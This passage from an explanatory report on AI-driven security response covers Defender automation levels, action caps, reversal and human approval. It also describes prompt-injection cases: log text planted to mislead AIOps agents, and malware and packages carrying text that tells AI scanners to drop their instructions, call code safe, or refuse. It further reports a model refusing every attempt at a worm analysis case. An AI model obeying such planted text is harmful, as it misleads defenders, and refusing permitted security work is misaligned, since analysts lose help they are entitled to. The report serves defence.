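Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to transfer readily to AI systems in a SOC, though they haven't tested this. It's less clear that the defence would transfer. AIOpsShield can hide outsiders' text because an agent rarely needs it to fix a broken website, but in a malware investigation the attacker's text is often the evidence. If the defence replaces a malicious web address with "Address 7", the agent can see that three laptops contacted it, but can't look up the real address in a list of known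 threats. A SOC would need a separate tool to look up the real address and return only the result.

### Malware with a message for the analyst

The third route has already appeared in real malware. In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) found that the program contained text telling any language model that read it to abandon its instructions and report no malware. Check Point's separate announcement, *AI Evasion*, calls this the first documented case of its kind.

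The attempt failed when Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The program, which its author named Skynet, also seemed unfinished. It set up resources that it never used, and it printed the collected data to the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research thinks it may have been an experiment.

Koi Security later found similar text in a package on npm, a public library of code that programmers add to their own software. The package imitated a popular tool for checking code, and it contained a message telling AI scanners that the package was safe. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that message. Developers of ordinary software have little reason to include such text, so it can be a useful warning sign, although security researchers' test files may contain it too.

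In June 2026, the technique appeared in a larger campaign against Python programmers. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) reports 23 newly identified malicious package versions, in addition to 37 found earlier. Some samples contained text that Python ignores when the program runs but that a language model might read as instructions.

This text seems to have a different purpose from the earlier examples. According to Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), it may make a model refuse to continue, become confused or reach a verdict before it gets to the malicious code. Refusal is a realistic concern, since Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at the worm case in SecRespond even without text planted to cause a refusal.

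The June reports show that criminals are using the technique, but not that it has fooled any particular security product. Schneier notes that conventional checks still work, including searches for known patterns and rules about a program's behaviour. The technique is most dangerous to a tool that asks a language model first and treats anything other than "malicious" as safe. If the model refuses or fails to finish, a safer tool would send the file to another check and then, if necessary, to a person.

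### Evidence the attacker can't write

The best way to resist all three attacks is to confirm important decisions with evidence that the attacker can't easily influence. For malware, this usually means observing what the program does, because text addressed to a language model doesn't change the program's behaviour. But behaviour isn't perfect evidence. Skynet also checked for signs of a sandbox so it could stop before revealing anything.

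Two detectors may not provide independent evidence. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which two "independent" detection engines raised alerts about one computer within the same second. The attack was real, and Defender was right to isolate the computer. But both engines analyzed activity on that computer, so an attacker who could stage suspicious activity there might have triggered both. A better second source of evidence would be outside the computer, such as records from the network equipment, the company's schedule of approved changes, or a phone call to the user.

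Some checks can reveal tampering with the records. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events that each program sent with those that arrived, since a mismatch may mean somebody has added, removed or changed events. It also suggests checking whether one customer or source accounts for most of the bad results, such as 90% of a tool's reported failures.

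The first check wouldn't have stopped the attack on AIOps agents, because the logs were genuine and accurately recorded false text that an outsider had supplied. The agent needed to test whether the explanation in the logs was true. If a log entry lists the software's version as the cause of a fault, the agent could check the maker's documentation or try the proposed fix on a copy of the system.

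Extra checks delay the response. At QNET, Defender took 128 seconds from the first alert to complete the isolation, including 102 seconds to reach the decision. Waiting for a phone call could easily double the total. By the threshold formula given earlier, that delay isn't worthwhile for an ordinary laptop, but it makes much more sense before disabling an administrator's account or a critical server.

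Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey AI in network and IT operations in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that read records and diagnose faults, but the evidence becomes much less complete as agents gain the power to change systems. They conclude that agents with more authority need stronger evidence and safeguards enforced by something other than the agent.

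### Protecting the accounts needed for repair

Microsoft told CSO Online it had no comment on Enriquez's paper, but said customers can exclude particular users and devices from automatic action and reverse any action. Reversal helps only if someone can still sign in to do it. If Defender had left one administrator account working in the 18-account test, its user could have restored the other 17, perhaps within minutes.

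But a complete exemption would make that account an obvious target. CISA's *Disable On-Premise Active Directory (AD) Accounts with Privileged Roles in Entra ID* recommends disabling certain administrator accounts that work both on a company's own network and in its cloud services, because attackers abuse them. (CISA is the US government's cybersecurity agency, and Entra ID is Microsoft's cloud system for managing accounts.) An attacker who steals one of these accounts can move between the network and the cloud services.

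Having separate administrators for the two systems should also help against a provoked lockout. If the defence disables every account on the local network, a cloud administrator may still be able to undo it. For the few accounts that must keep working, the tool could end open sessions, require a physical security key at the next sign-in and alert a person. An intruder with only a stolen password would lose access, but the real administrator could get back in.

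Essential servers need similar treatment. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment that depends on a machine's role. It covers domain controllers, which check sign-ins, and the servers that computers need to find websites and join the network. Completely isolating one of these servers could stop much of the company from working, so Defender restricts only some of that server's functions.

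### Switching automation off also helps attackers

A company that turned off automatic containment after reading about Enriquez's test would give many attackers what they want. MITRE's widely used catalogue of attack techniques includes *Exploitation for Defense Impairment*, in which attackers break into security software to weaken or disable it. Microsoft told CSO Online that opting out materially increases a customer's risk, because even a few extra minutes can matter.

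One of Microsoft's cases supports this. About half an hour after an attack began, the attackers used a stolen account to try to encrypt computers across the network, working from a machine that Defender didn't protect. Microsoft says Defender had already contained the account, so the encryption failed on the computers Defender protected. The attackers tried again the same day with other stolen accounts, and Defender stopped them again. Microsoft chose this example, so it doesn't show how often automatic containment succeeds. But in this case, waiting for approval could have led to serious damage.

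Suppose automatic containment prevents 20 units of harm in each of 30 attacks a year, or 600 units in total. Suppose also that attackers provoke a lockout once every five years, and that each lockout causes 1,000 units of harm, an average of 200 a year. Full automation is then better than no automation by 400 units a year.

Protecting one administrator account is better still. If a quick reversal cuts the loss from a lockout to 100 units, the average loss from lockouts falls to 20 units a year. Even if the exception lets one more attack succeed each year, the company is ahead by 560 units. But with these numbers, full automation stops being worthwhile at three lockouts every five years, and attackers might provoke more lockouts if the first few worked.

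Ullrich thinks automatic isolation is most important for organisations with too few security staff, but warns that it is dangerous if nobody configures it. Those organisations are probably the least likely to choose exceptions carefully or test them, so the vendor's default settings will matter most for them. A sensible default would be to require a person's approval before disabling a network's last working administrator account.

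## How tools limit the damage a wrong action can do

A rule that protects the last working administrator account applies no matter how confident the software is that an intruder controls that account. Companies and vendors can set several similar limits. These reduce the harm from a wrong verdict, usually by slowing the response or leaving more work to people, but they don't make verdicts more accurate.

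| Limit | Failure it addresses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of permitted actions | The model invents a destructive command | The tool can't make repairs that aren't on the list |
| Check on each target | The action hits the wrong machine, or one that many others depend on | Time before each action, and the work of keeping network records up to date |
| Protected machines and accounts | The tool disables something the company can't work without | An attacker can use whatever the tool leaves alone |
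| Cap on machines changed per hour | One wrong verdict takes down the whole company | Slower containment of a real outbreak |
| Isolation that expires | Nobody notices that a healthy machine is still offline | An infected machine may reconnect before anyone has cleaned it |
| Quarantine instead of deletion | The tool destroys a harmless file | Someone has to manage the stored files |
| Tested way to undo | A machine stays broken after someone has found the mistake | Staff time for the tests |

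### Which actions the tool may take

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, uses the term "action envelope" for the set of actions the software can take without asking. An accountable person defines the envelope in advance, and it includes only actions the organisation can reverse quickly enough. Any other action needs approval, and if it can't wait for approval, the software can't take it. "Quickly enough" depends on the machine, since four hours offline may be tolerable for a laptop but not for a payroll server.

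*SENTINEL-RL* also lets its agent take only reversible actions on its own. It classes ending a user's session as reversible and wiping data as irreversible. But a user whose session is ended by mistake can still lose unsaved work, so someone has to check whether each action classed as reversible really is.

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is mostly limited to containment. According to Microsoft, the feature can block or isolate devices and disable or restrict accounts, while the customer's security team handles cleanup and brings machines back online.

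### Checking what the action will hit

A permitted action can still affect the wrong machine. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes two warnings that an analyst may see before telling other computers to stop communicating with a device. The first appears if another device is using the same network address, and the second if the device is network equipment, such as a router, because blocking it could disconnect every device that connects through it. An automatic tool would need to treat warnings like these as reasons to stop.

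The number of machines listed in an order can also understate how many it affects. Isolating one server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual machine on it.

*SENTINEL-RL* tries each containment action on a digital twin of the network first, so that the agent doesn't quarantine the only server that computers use to look up addresses. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers repairs to large networks, describes checking whether enough spare equipment is available to do the target's work and whether other work in progress could make the disruption worse. Both approaches need accurate records. The simulation can't predict what will happen to a new server if nobody has added it to those records.

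The limit should also be an absolute number. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026), which deals with faults in online services, scores each possible repair by how safely a team could reverse it:

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*ₘₐₓ) × (1 − *r*)

Here *B* is the repair's blast radius, *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest blast radius among the options for that incident, and *r* rates, from 0 to 1, how easily a team can undo that type of repair. The tool acts by itself if the score is high enough. Restarting has an *r* of only 0.10. If the only option is to restart ten servers, the score is 0.10. If the model also suggests a repair that would affect 1,000 servers, the score for the same restart rises to 0.99, although the restart is no safer. A rule against restarting more than five servers without approval doesn't have this problem.

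### Protected machines and accounts

Microsoft Defender customers can exempt accounts, device groups and network addresses from attack disruption. Microsoft advises against this in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, because exemptions weaken the protection. Exempting a device group also affects Defender's other automated investigations and repairs on those devices. The security company Blumira, by contrast, recommends switching off its own automatic isolation on domain controllers and other critical servers.

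Defender has several "semi" levels of automation, which require approval for some or all ordinary repairs. But according to Microsoft, attack disruption can still act without approval on devices at these levels. Only devices set to "no automated response" are exempt. An administrator who chose a semi level for the payroll server could easily believe, wrongly, that nothing will happen to it without her approval.

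Companies can also let particular programs keep their network connection on an isolated machine. The blog post *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (trackr.live, 2026) notes that exceptions written for manual isolation now also apply to automatic isolation. It recommends reviewing them first, since a broad exception could leave an attacker with a working connection.

### A model that chooses but can't write commands

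*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, which Koutidis and colleagues published in 2026, combines several of these limits. The system works as follows:

1. Software on each computer sends its logs to a central manager, which groups related events into an incident.
2. A language model reads the incident and selects an *intent* from a list of six: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user, or run a script based on one of the manager's templates. It also supplies the *argument*, such as the address to block.
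3. The manager checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right form.
4. The manager inserts the argument into a fixed command template for that computer's operating system.
5. The manager checks that the finished command uses only permitted programs and contains no characters that could start a second command. The software on the computer then runs it.

Text planted in a log could cause the model to append an instruction to delete files to the address it is trying to block. The manager would reject this argument because it no longer has the form of an address. The system also limits the number of actions in each cycle and enforces a delay before a rule can act on the same target again.

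Checking an argument's form doesn't reveal whether the target is malicious. A supplier's address has the same form as an attacker's and would pass every check. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still influence which intent and argument the model chooses.

The short list also limits what the system can repair. The list has no intent for patching a program or restoring an earlier configuration, so people would have to finish most recoveries. Koutidis and colleagues suggest a longer list or human approval for this work. Deletion could probably be removed from the list with little loss, because a quarantined file can't run either.

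### How well the filter found planted text

A separate filter screens the logs before the main model processes them. It uses a language model to distinguish entries that describe an attack from entries that contain instructions, and it blocks those with instructions. It also checks the main model's answers for private information.

For the test, Koutidis and colleagues took 150 prompts designed to make chatbots misbehave from three public collections and placed them in text that looked like logs. They added 50 versions disguised with tricks such as lookalike letters or encoding, and 1,000 harmless log lines. Without the filter, the model detected 50 of the 200 hostile texts (25.0%). With the filter, the system detected 189 (94.5%) and wrongly blocked one harmless line, a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

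The 25% is how often the model recognised hostile text when asked to classify it, so the other 75% would not necessarily have led to a harmful action. The false-positive rate is based on a single mistake, so the true rate could plausibly be five times as high.

The choice of hostile texts matters more, because requests meant to make a chatbot misbehave look out of place in a log, while the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted looked like ordinary troubleshooting advice. Most of those explanations got past the filters that Pasquini and colleagues tried. Koutidis and colleagues cite that attack as the threat they have in mind, but their test doesn't show whether their filter would catch it. They also didn't test instructions split across several log lines.

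Blocking can help an attacker because the main model never analyses a request that the filter blocks. An attacker who only wants to avoid a response could include obvious instructions to trigger the filter, so blocked alerts need to go to a person or another tool.

The filter raised the median time per request from 0.31 seconds to 14.14 on the researchers' computer. That delay is acceptable for a response that takes minutes, but too long for checking every sign-in. Putting a smaller model in front of the filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58% of the hostile texts.

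### What happened in the live test

Koutidis and colleagues also imitated three attacks on a working installation. These produced 54 alerts, and the model proposed 41 actions:

| Attack | What the model proposed | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated password guessing | Block the attacker's address (36 times) | Yes |
| A program giving an outsider control of the computer | Stop a process (once) | Right intent, wrong target |
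| Misuse of a genuine account | Block the attacker's address (4 times) | Wrong intent, because the account stayed active |

In the second attack, the model took its target from the alert's description instead of using the process number in the log. The manager would have rejected this target because it didn't have the form of a process number. That check wouldn't have caught the mistake if the model had chosen the number of another process.

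The paper says the fixed list contained the third result, which it calls "intent drift", but this is true only in the sense that the model chose a permitted action. Blocking an address is on the list, so the manager could have carried out all four blocks while the attacker kept the account. No command reached a machine in any of the three attacks because the researchers had set the system to require approval for everything and approved nothing.

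Of the 41 proposals, 36 were right, but all 36 were for the password-guessing attack. The model got the other two attacks wrong. The test included no false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the system would leave a healthy machine alone. No commands ran, so it also doesn't show whether the cap on actions works, how much disruption a wrong action would cause or how easily someone could undo it.

### AgentSOC's ranking of options

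The constrained system has no measure of how much an action would disrupt the company. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, propose one. A language model suggests explanations for an alert, and a second component checks them against a map of the network and users' access rights. AgentSOC then ranks the possible responses with this formula:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

An organisation can change the two weights. In the paper's one worked case, a finance employee's account tries to reach a database it has never used before:

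| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's computer | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable her account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep watching | 0.15 | 0 | 0.105 |

With these weights, business impact can change which containment action ranks first, but it can't make watching the best option. Even if isolating the computer had the maximum impact of 1, its score would be 0.344, more than three times the score for watching. The formula also leaves out the probability that the detection is right, which determined the earlier threshold for isolating a laptop or a server.

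A separate policy check has to prevent the worst mistakes. AgentSOC sends responses with a high expected impact to an analyst and lets lower-risk ones proceed. It starts with a dry run, which records the actions it would have taken without carrying them out.

The language model had suggested that a harmless configuration mistake might explain the alert, but AgentSOC rejected this because it found no service or scheduled task linked to the employee. If the company's records were incomplete, the same check could reject the correct explanation.

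The proof of concept used 5,000 sign-in events sampled from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an invented network of 50 nodes. Roy and Singh estimated business impact with simple rules instead of live data, and AgentSOC took no live actions. They report that it handled the case in about half a second, but didn't measure how often it chose the right response. The paper shows how such a ranking could work, but provides almost no evidence that its rankings are good.

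### A wrong verdict on 5,000 laptops

A cap on the number of automated actions limits the damage even if every earlier check fails. Palo Alto Networks' *Automation settings* lets an administrator set both numbers in "Isolate endpoint on up to _ endpoints in _ hour/s" and has separate caps for running scripts and stopping processes. If the administrator turns a cap off, that action has no limit.

Suppose that a faulty update labels a harmless program as malware on 5,000 of a company's laptops, and an automatic rule isolates every laptop with that verdict. The security team discovers the mistake after 30 minutes and stops the rule. Suppose also that the team can reconnect 98% of the laptops remotely and has to repair the rest by hand:

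| Limit on isolation | Laptops isolated in 30 minutes | Laptops to repair by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 100 |
| 100 a minute and 1,500 an hour | 1,500 | 30 |
| 50 an hour | 50 | 1 |

The middle row uses Microsoft's limits on other software that requests isolation through Defender. The software would reach the hourly limit after 15 minutes. A help desk that can repair 20 laptops a day would need five days to recover without a cap, but with a cap of 50 it could repair the single laptop the same day.

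If an hourly cap of 50 laptops resets on the hour, a mistake that begins at 9:45 could isolate 50 laptops immediately and another 50 at 10:00. A cap may also delay discovery, because 50 disconnected people make fewer complaints than 5,000 would. But even if the team took three hours to notice, the tool would isolate only about 150 laptops.

A cap covers only the actions that pass through it. If three products can each isolate 50 laptops an hour, together they can isolate 150. A cap on a company's automation rules also doesn't limit what antivirus software deletes on its own, such as DigiCert's root certificates.

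Google met this problem in its data centres, where many kinds of automation could take machines out of service. In slides from a 2018 conference, published by the computing association USENIX, Google engineers describe a central service that checks such actions and limits their rate. Faults in the automation had different causes but did damage in the same way, so one shared limit could protect against all of them.

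Training a model to stay within a limit is weaker protection than enforcing the limit. For each exercise in a simulated network, *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) gives a program a budget of 50 machine rebuilds and ten responses made without clear evidence. The paper measures how often the program exceeds these budgets but doesn't claim to guarantee that it will stay within them. Separate software that refuses the 51st rebuild would enforce that limit every time.

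### The same cap in a real outbreak

Now suppose that the malware is real, and the number of infected laptops still online doubles every hour. The tool finds all of them immediately but can isolate only 50 at the start of each hour. The table shows how many are still online just before the next batch:

| Infected at the start | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
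| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 140 | 180 | 420 |

With 80 infections, the tool eventually catches up, but it has to isolate 120 laptops instead of 80. With 100, the malware spreads exactly as fast as the tool can isolate machines. With 120, the malware spreads faster than the tool can isolate machines, even though the tool has identified every infected laptop correctly.

In the last case, the malware has infected 620 laptops after four hours, including the 200 that the tool has isolated. Without the cap, the tool would have stopped the malware at 120 laptops. At the earlier estimate of 20 units of harm per infection, the 500 additional infections add 10,000 units of harm. In the false alarm, the cap kept the tool from wrongly isolating 4,950 laptops, at 1 unit of harm each. With these numbers, the cap is worthwhile only if company-wide false alarms are more than twice as common as outbreaks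 of this size.

The cap does less harm if someone can lift it quickly. If the tool alerts someone when it reaches 50, and that person lifts the cap 30 minutes later, the number of infected laptops still online will have grown from 70 to about 99. The delay adds about 29 infections, or 580 units. The alert would also help the team discover a false alarm sooner.

A company can also set different caps for different actions. It might limit isolation to 50 laptops an hour but allow the tool to stop the malicious process, a milder step, on up to 1,000.

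### When isolation ends by itself

An expiry time releases a healthy machine that was isolated by mistake and then forgotten. Microsoft puts a time limit on automatic isolation, and Defender releases a user account from automatic containment within five days. But a manually isolated machine stays isolated until someone releases it, according to the security company Attic Security.

In Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, automatic isolation lasts one day by default. If this tool isolated the accounts laptop at 6:45 on Friday evening, the laptop could reconnect on Saturday evening with the malware still on it, before anyone returned to work. A safer rule would check the laptop again before releasing it, or extend the isolation through the weekend.

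### Testing the way back

Quarantine makes a mistake easier to reverse, but the machine may not work properly until someone reverses it, as happened with DigiCert's root certificates.

Releasing a machine from isolation can also fail. Microsoft warns that some machines that reach the internet through a web proxy may not recover from isolation. Machines that send all their traffic through a VPN (an encrypted connection to the company's network) lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated, so a remote command to release them may never arrive. Microsoft provides a script that forces a machine out of isolation, but it works only on certain versions of Windows. Each script is for one machine and expires after three days, so this is not a practical way to release 5,000 laptops.

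Mistakes can also take effect late. If a laptop is offline when Defender orders its isolation, Defender keeps trying for up to three days. If a team reverses a wrong verdict on Friday without checking for pending orders, some laptops may still lose their connection on Monday morning.

*SENTINEL-RL* attaches a reversal script to every action so that an analyst can undo it with one click. But the agent writes the script, which could also contain a mistake. A team can test the script by isolating a few spare machines, including one that uses the VPN, and checking that it reconnects them.

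Some systems undo their own actions. The network repair system in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* saves a device's settings before changing them and restores them if later checks fail. This approach depends on reliable checks. Google describes earlier automation that tested a group of servers, applied a fix after each failed test and stopped if the fix failed several times. Some tests failed at random, and the unnecessary fixes could leave the servers in an inconsistent state. Isolating a machine to contain malware always makes its connection look broken, so a malware tool's checks also have to distinguish intended disruption from unintended disruption.

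Someone needs permission to undo a wrong action. To release a contained user, an analyst needs Microsoft's Global Administrator role, which Microsoft recommends reserving for emergencies. An organization should therefore make sure that at least one account it protects from automatic action has that role.

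## How people approve, supervise and reverse the tool's actions

Caps and reversal scripts limit the harm from a tool's actions. A company can also require a person to approve each action before the tool takes it, which is called having a *human in the loop*. With a *human on the loop*, the tool acts without waiting for approval, while a person supervises and can stop or reverse its actions. Microsoft Defender offers both arrangements.

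### Defender's five automation levels

Customers of Defender for Endpoint choose one of five automation levels for each group of devices. According to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, the level determines what happens when an automated investigation finds a malicious file:

| Level | File in a temporary folder | File in an ordinary folder | File in the Windows folder |
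|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | Defender acts | Defender acts | Defender acts |
| Approval for core folders | Defender acts | Defender acts | Waits for approval |
| Approval outside temporary folders | Defender acts | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| Approval for all folders | Waits for approval | Waits for approval | Waits for approval |
| No automated response | No investigation | No investigation | No investigation |

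Microsoft's *Review remediation actions following an automated investigation* lists the Downloads folder as temporary. If the accounts clerk saved the fake invoice there and Defender judged it malicious, Defender could quarantine it without approval at two of the three partial levels. If the verdict is only "suspicious", the action waits for approval at all three levels, wherever the file is.

A file's folder is a rough guide to how much harm a wrong action could do. Removing a harmless file from the Windows folder can disable the computer, as McAfee's customers found in 2010, while removing one from Downloads usually just leaves someone without a document for a few hours. But some malware copies itself into the Windows folder, and all three partial levels would leave it there until someone approved its removal. The folder also doesn't show how important the machine is, so a company can put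 its servers in a separate device group with a stricter level.

At the lowest level, Defender doesn't investigate, so it proposes no actions for people to approve, though the antivirus software can still remove files. The partial levels don't restrict automatic attack disruption.

### What happens when nobody answers

Defender lists actions that need approval in its Action center. An analyst can open the investigation behind each action or search the underlying records, then approve or reject the action. If nobody approves or rejects it within seven days, Defender treats it as rejected.

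If Defender proposes to quarantine a file and nobody responds within a week, the proposal expires and the file stays where it is. This could happen at a company whose only administrator is away on a week's holiday. Microsoft advises customers to respond quickly so that investigations can finish on time.

An administrator may not know that a proposal is waiting for approval. Fox (2022), in *Notification for pending actions*, complained on Microsoft's forum that Defender didn't notify him about pending actions such as deleting an email. In 2024, another user found that the notification settings covered failed and completed actions but not pending ones, and Fox replied that he had written a script to email himself about them. Microsoft may have added these notifications since.

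By default, customers who joined before 16 August 2020 and never defined any device groups must approve actions in all folders, while newer customers get full automation. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) points out that proposals awaiting an older customer's approval may have been expiring unseen for years. Everywan sells round-the-clock monitoring and doesn't know how many companies this affects. Microsoft announced on its blog that it was moving older customers who had signed up for previews to full automation in February 2021, so they no longer have this problem (israelcohen, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, 2021).

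Microsoft's documentation still described all five levels and the seven-day limit when Everywan checked on 31 August 2026. Microsoft's notice about merging endpoint investigations into its antivirus software that September doesn't cover what happens to the levels or the approval list. Antivirus software usually quarantines files without asking, so fewer actions may now wait for approval than a customer would expect from its settings. A company that relies on approval should put a harmless test file on a spare machine and check whether Defender waits for approval.

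Microsoft is removing human approval for some actions on email. A Microsoft roadmap entry, last updated in February 2026, describes a feature that automatically approves actions against groups of similar malicious emails when those actions are proposed in Microsoft's investigations.

### Reversing an action afterwards

Defender's Action center also keeps a history of completed actions. An analyst can reverse most of them there, including isolating a device, containing a user, quarantining a file, stopping a service and removing a scheduled task. If Defender has quarantined the same harmless file on many machines, the analyst can release all the copies at once. Only security administrators and global administrators can reverse a quarantine, so a junior analyst who notices the mistake at night may have to call one of them.

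Killing a process isn't on the list of reversible actions, presumably because the contents of its memory are lost.

Other software can accidentally reverse a correct action. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. If Defender disables an account during an attack, the script could switch it back on while the attacker still has the password.

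### What the 40% figure leaves out

Microsoft recommends full automation for all customers. It says customers who used it had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed over "the past year" than customers at lower levels of automation. The figure appears to describe 2020, because israelcohen gave the same one in January 2021, also for "the past year".

The figure suggests that slow approval leaves malware in place. If both groups had faced the same malware and full automation had removed all of it, the other group would have removed about 71%. The remaining 29% would be proposals that people had rejected, not yet answered or allowed to expire. israelcohen also mentions thousands of cases in which fully automated organisations contained a threat while others stayed at high risk because approval was slow.

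But the groups may not have faced the same malware. Customers chose their own level or kept a default, and Microsoft doesn't say whether it adjusted for the number of machines or the kind of company. A hospital with fragile equipment may be more likely to require approval than a small office that downloads a lot of untrusted software.

Even a fair comparison of malware removed wouldn't show how often full automation removed something harmless. In the units from the earlier examples, removing 40 more pieces of malware in time might prevent 800 units of harm. Four mistaken removals that each took down a critical server, at 200 units each, would cancel that benefit. Microsoft calls full automation "reliable, efficient, and safe" but publishes no rate of wrongful removals alongside the 40%, so customers can't do this calculation.

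### Approving first or supervising afterwards

Whether approval is worthwhile depends on the cost of waiting and on how many mistakes the approver catches. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a critical server is infected. As before, wrongly isolating it does 200 units of harm, and isolating it in time prevents 20. Waiting for approval lets the malware do half of that damage, or 10 units. The table assumes that the approver never rejects a correct action:

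| Policy | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Never isolate the server | 18 |
| The tool isolates it immediately, and nobody checks | 20 |
| A person approves first and catches 80% of mistakes | 13 |
| A person approves first and catches 30% of mistakes | 23 |
| The tool acts immediately, and a person reverses mistakes in time to avoid 75% of the outage | 5 |
| The tool acts immediately, and a person reverses mistakes in time to avoid 25% of the outage | 15 |

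A careless approver is the worst option here, because the company responds later and still suffers most of the tool's mistakes. Requiring approval is better than leaving the server alone only if the approver catches more than 55% of those mistakes.

Supervision works very well if someone notices the mistake quickly. It is useless when the tool wipes a disk, because the data is gone before anyone can object. It also does little for an ordinary laptop, where wrongful isolation causes only 1 unit of disruption, so the tool should act without approval. Requiring approval would add 9 units of expected malware damage to avoid at most 0.1 units of disruption.

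A tool can also take a milder step while it waits. In a PCQuest interview, Aaron Bugal of Sophos describes stopping a suspicious process from moving between systems, or preventing a user from opening more sessions, while analysts finish the investigation. On the server, this could reduce the 10 units lost to waiting without causing a full outage.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Defender's levels apply to a whole group of devices, and the partial levels depend on where a file is. Lenny Zeltser, who created a widely used toolkit for analysing malware, suggests setting authority separately for each kind of action. His Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), which he summarises in an article for SANS, has one row for each security job in which AI can make a serious or hard-to-reverse mistake.

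Zeltser sorts actions into five kinds: reading data, writing (making a change that can be undone), sending messages, spending money and deleting. For each kind, the company chooses one of five levels:

- *Manual*: a person does everything.
- *Advisory*: the AI recommends, and a person carries out the action.
- *Supervised*: the AI carries out the action after a person approves it.
- *Conditional*: the AI acts alone within set limits, and a person handles the exceptions.
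- *Independent*: the AI acts alone, and a person audits it afterwards.

Zeltser considers the move from supervised to conditional the biggest increase in authority, because the AI can then act without anyone approving each step. Every row also names a person accountable for the AI's actions and lists the events that should lead to the decision being reconsidered.

A company could fill in the matrix like this:

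| Action | Kind | Level | Accountable person | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine a file on a laptop | Delete | Conditional: only with a malicious verdict, and never a known Windows file | Head of endpoint security | Two harmless files quarantined in a quarter |
| Isolate a laptop | Write | Conditional: up to five laptops per incident | SOC manager | Two healthy laptops isolated in a quarter |
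| Wipe a server | Delete | Supervised: a person first confirms that a disk copy and a working backup exist | Head of IT operations | Any wipe of a healthy server |

Zeltser counts an action as a deletion if the AI can't undo it without a saved copy. The AI can reconnect an isolated laptop, but it can restore a quarantined file only from the quarantine store, which may be badly configured or may have discarded the file. Quarantine is therefore a deletion, and by the same test so is killing a process.

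The test helps find hidden dependence on backups, but the kind of action alone doesn't determine how much authority to give the tool. Quarantining one file and wiping a server are both deletions, but wiping a server could do far more harm. Isolating a laptop is easier to reverse than deleting a file, but it usually disrupts the owner's work more. Zeltser therefore also asks leaders to weigh the blast radius of a mistake against how quickly someone could reverse it.

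If a set number of mistakes triggers a review, a tool that acts more often is more likely to trigger one. Suppose 2% of the laptops a tool isolates are healthy, and two such mistakes in a quarter trigger a review. If the tool isolates 20 laptops a quarter, the chance of a review is about 6%. If it isolates 500, a review is almost certain, although the tool is no less accurate. A large company should probably set the limit as a percentage of isolations.

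A tool that isolates the wrong laptop 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of completing 20 isolations without a mistake. One quarter without errors is therefore weak evidence for giving more autonomy to a tool that acts rarely.

Zeltser gives every grant of authority an expiry date and recommends reopening the decision when the AI model changes significantly. Both would address a weakness in Defender's settings. When Microsoft changed its default level, it kept the levels customers had set for their device groups, so a level chosen in 2019 can stay in force long after the person who chose it has left the company. The expiry date only works if the accountable person checks the tool's record before renewing the grant.

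### Do people catch the tool's mistakes?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without checking it enough. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

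An approver who caught only the other 35% of mistakes would fall well short of the 55% needed in the server example. Trained analysts may do better than students in a simulator, but they also have to judge messier evidence than reliable instruments provide, often at the end of a long shift.

An accurate tool can make people more likely to approve its proposals without checking them. If 98 of every 100 proposals are right, an approver who accepts them all will rarely be reminded that she should have looked more closely.

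A heavy workload makes careful checking harder. Reviewing the 76 alerts a day in Canale's simulated company would take more than six hours at five minutes each. Up to 67% of incidents go unresolved, according to a 2023 report by the vendor Vectra AI cited in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024). Approval requests from a response tool add to this work unless the tool also removes some of it.

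Bono and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, measured whether AI saves time in working SOCs. They studied Microsoft's Security Copilot, a language-model assistant that summarises incidents, explains suspicious scripts and suggests responses. They matched 89 organisations that adopted it with 88 that hadn't, based on characteristics such as industry, country and which Microsoft products they had, then compared how incident resolution times changed in the two groups. The data covered 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024.

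Bono and colleagues found no clear change in how long incidents took to resolve in the first two months after adoption, perhaps because teams needed time to learn the tool. From the third month, incidents took about 30% less time to resolve than the comparison group's record would predict, though by their figures the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

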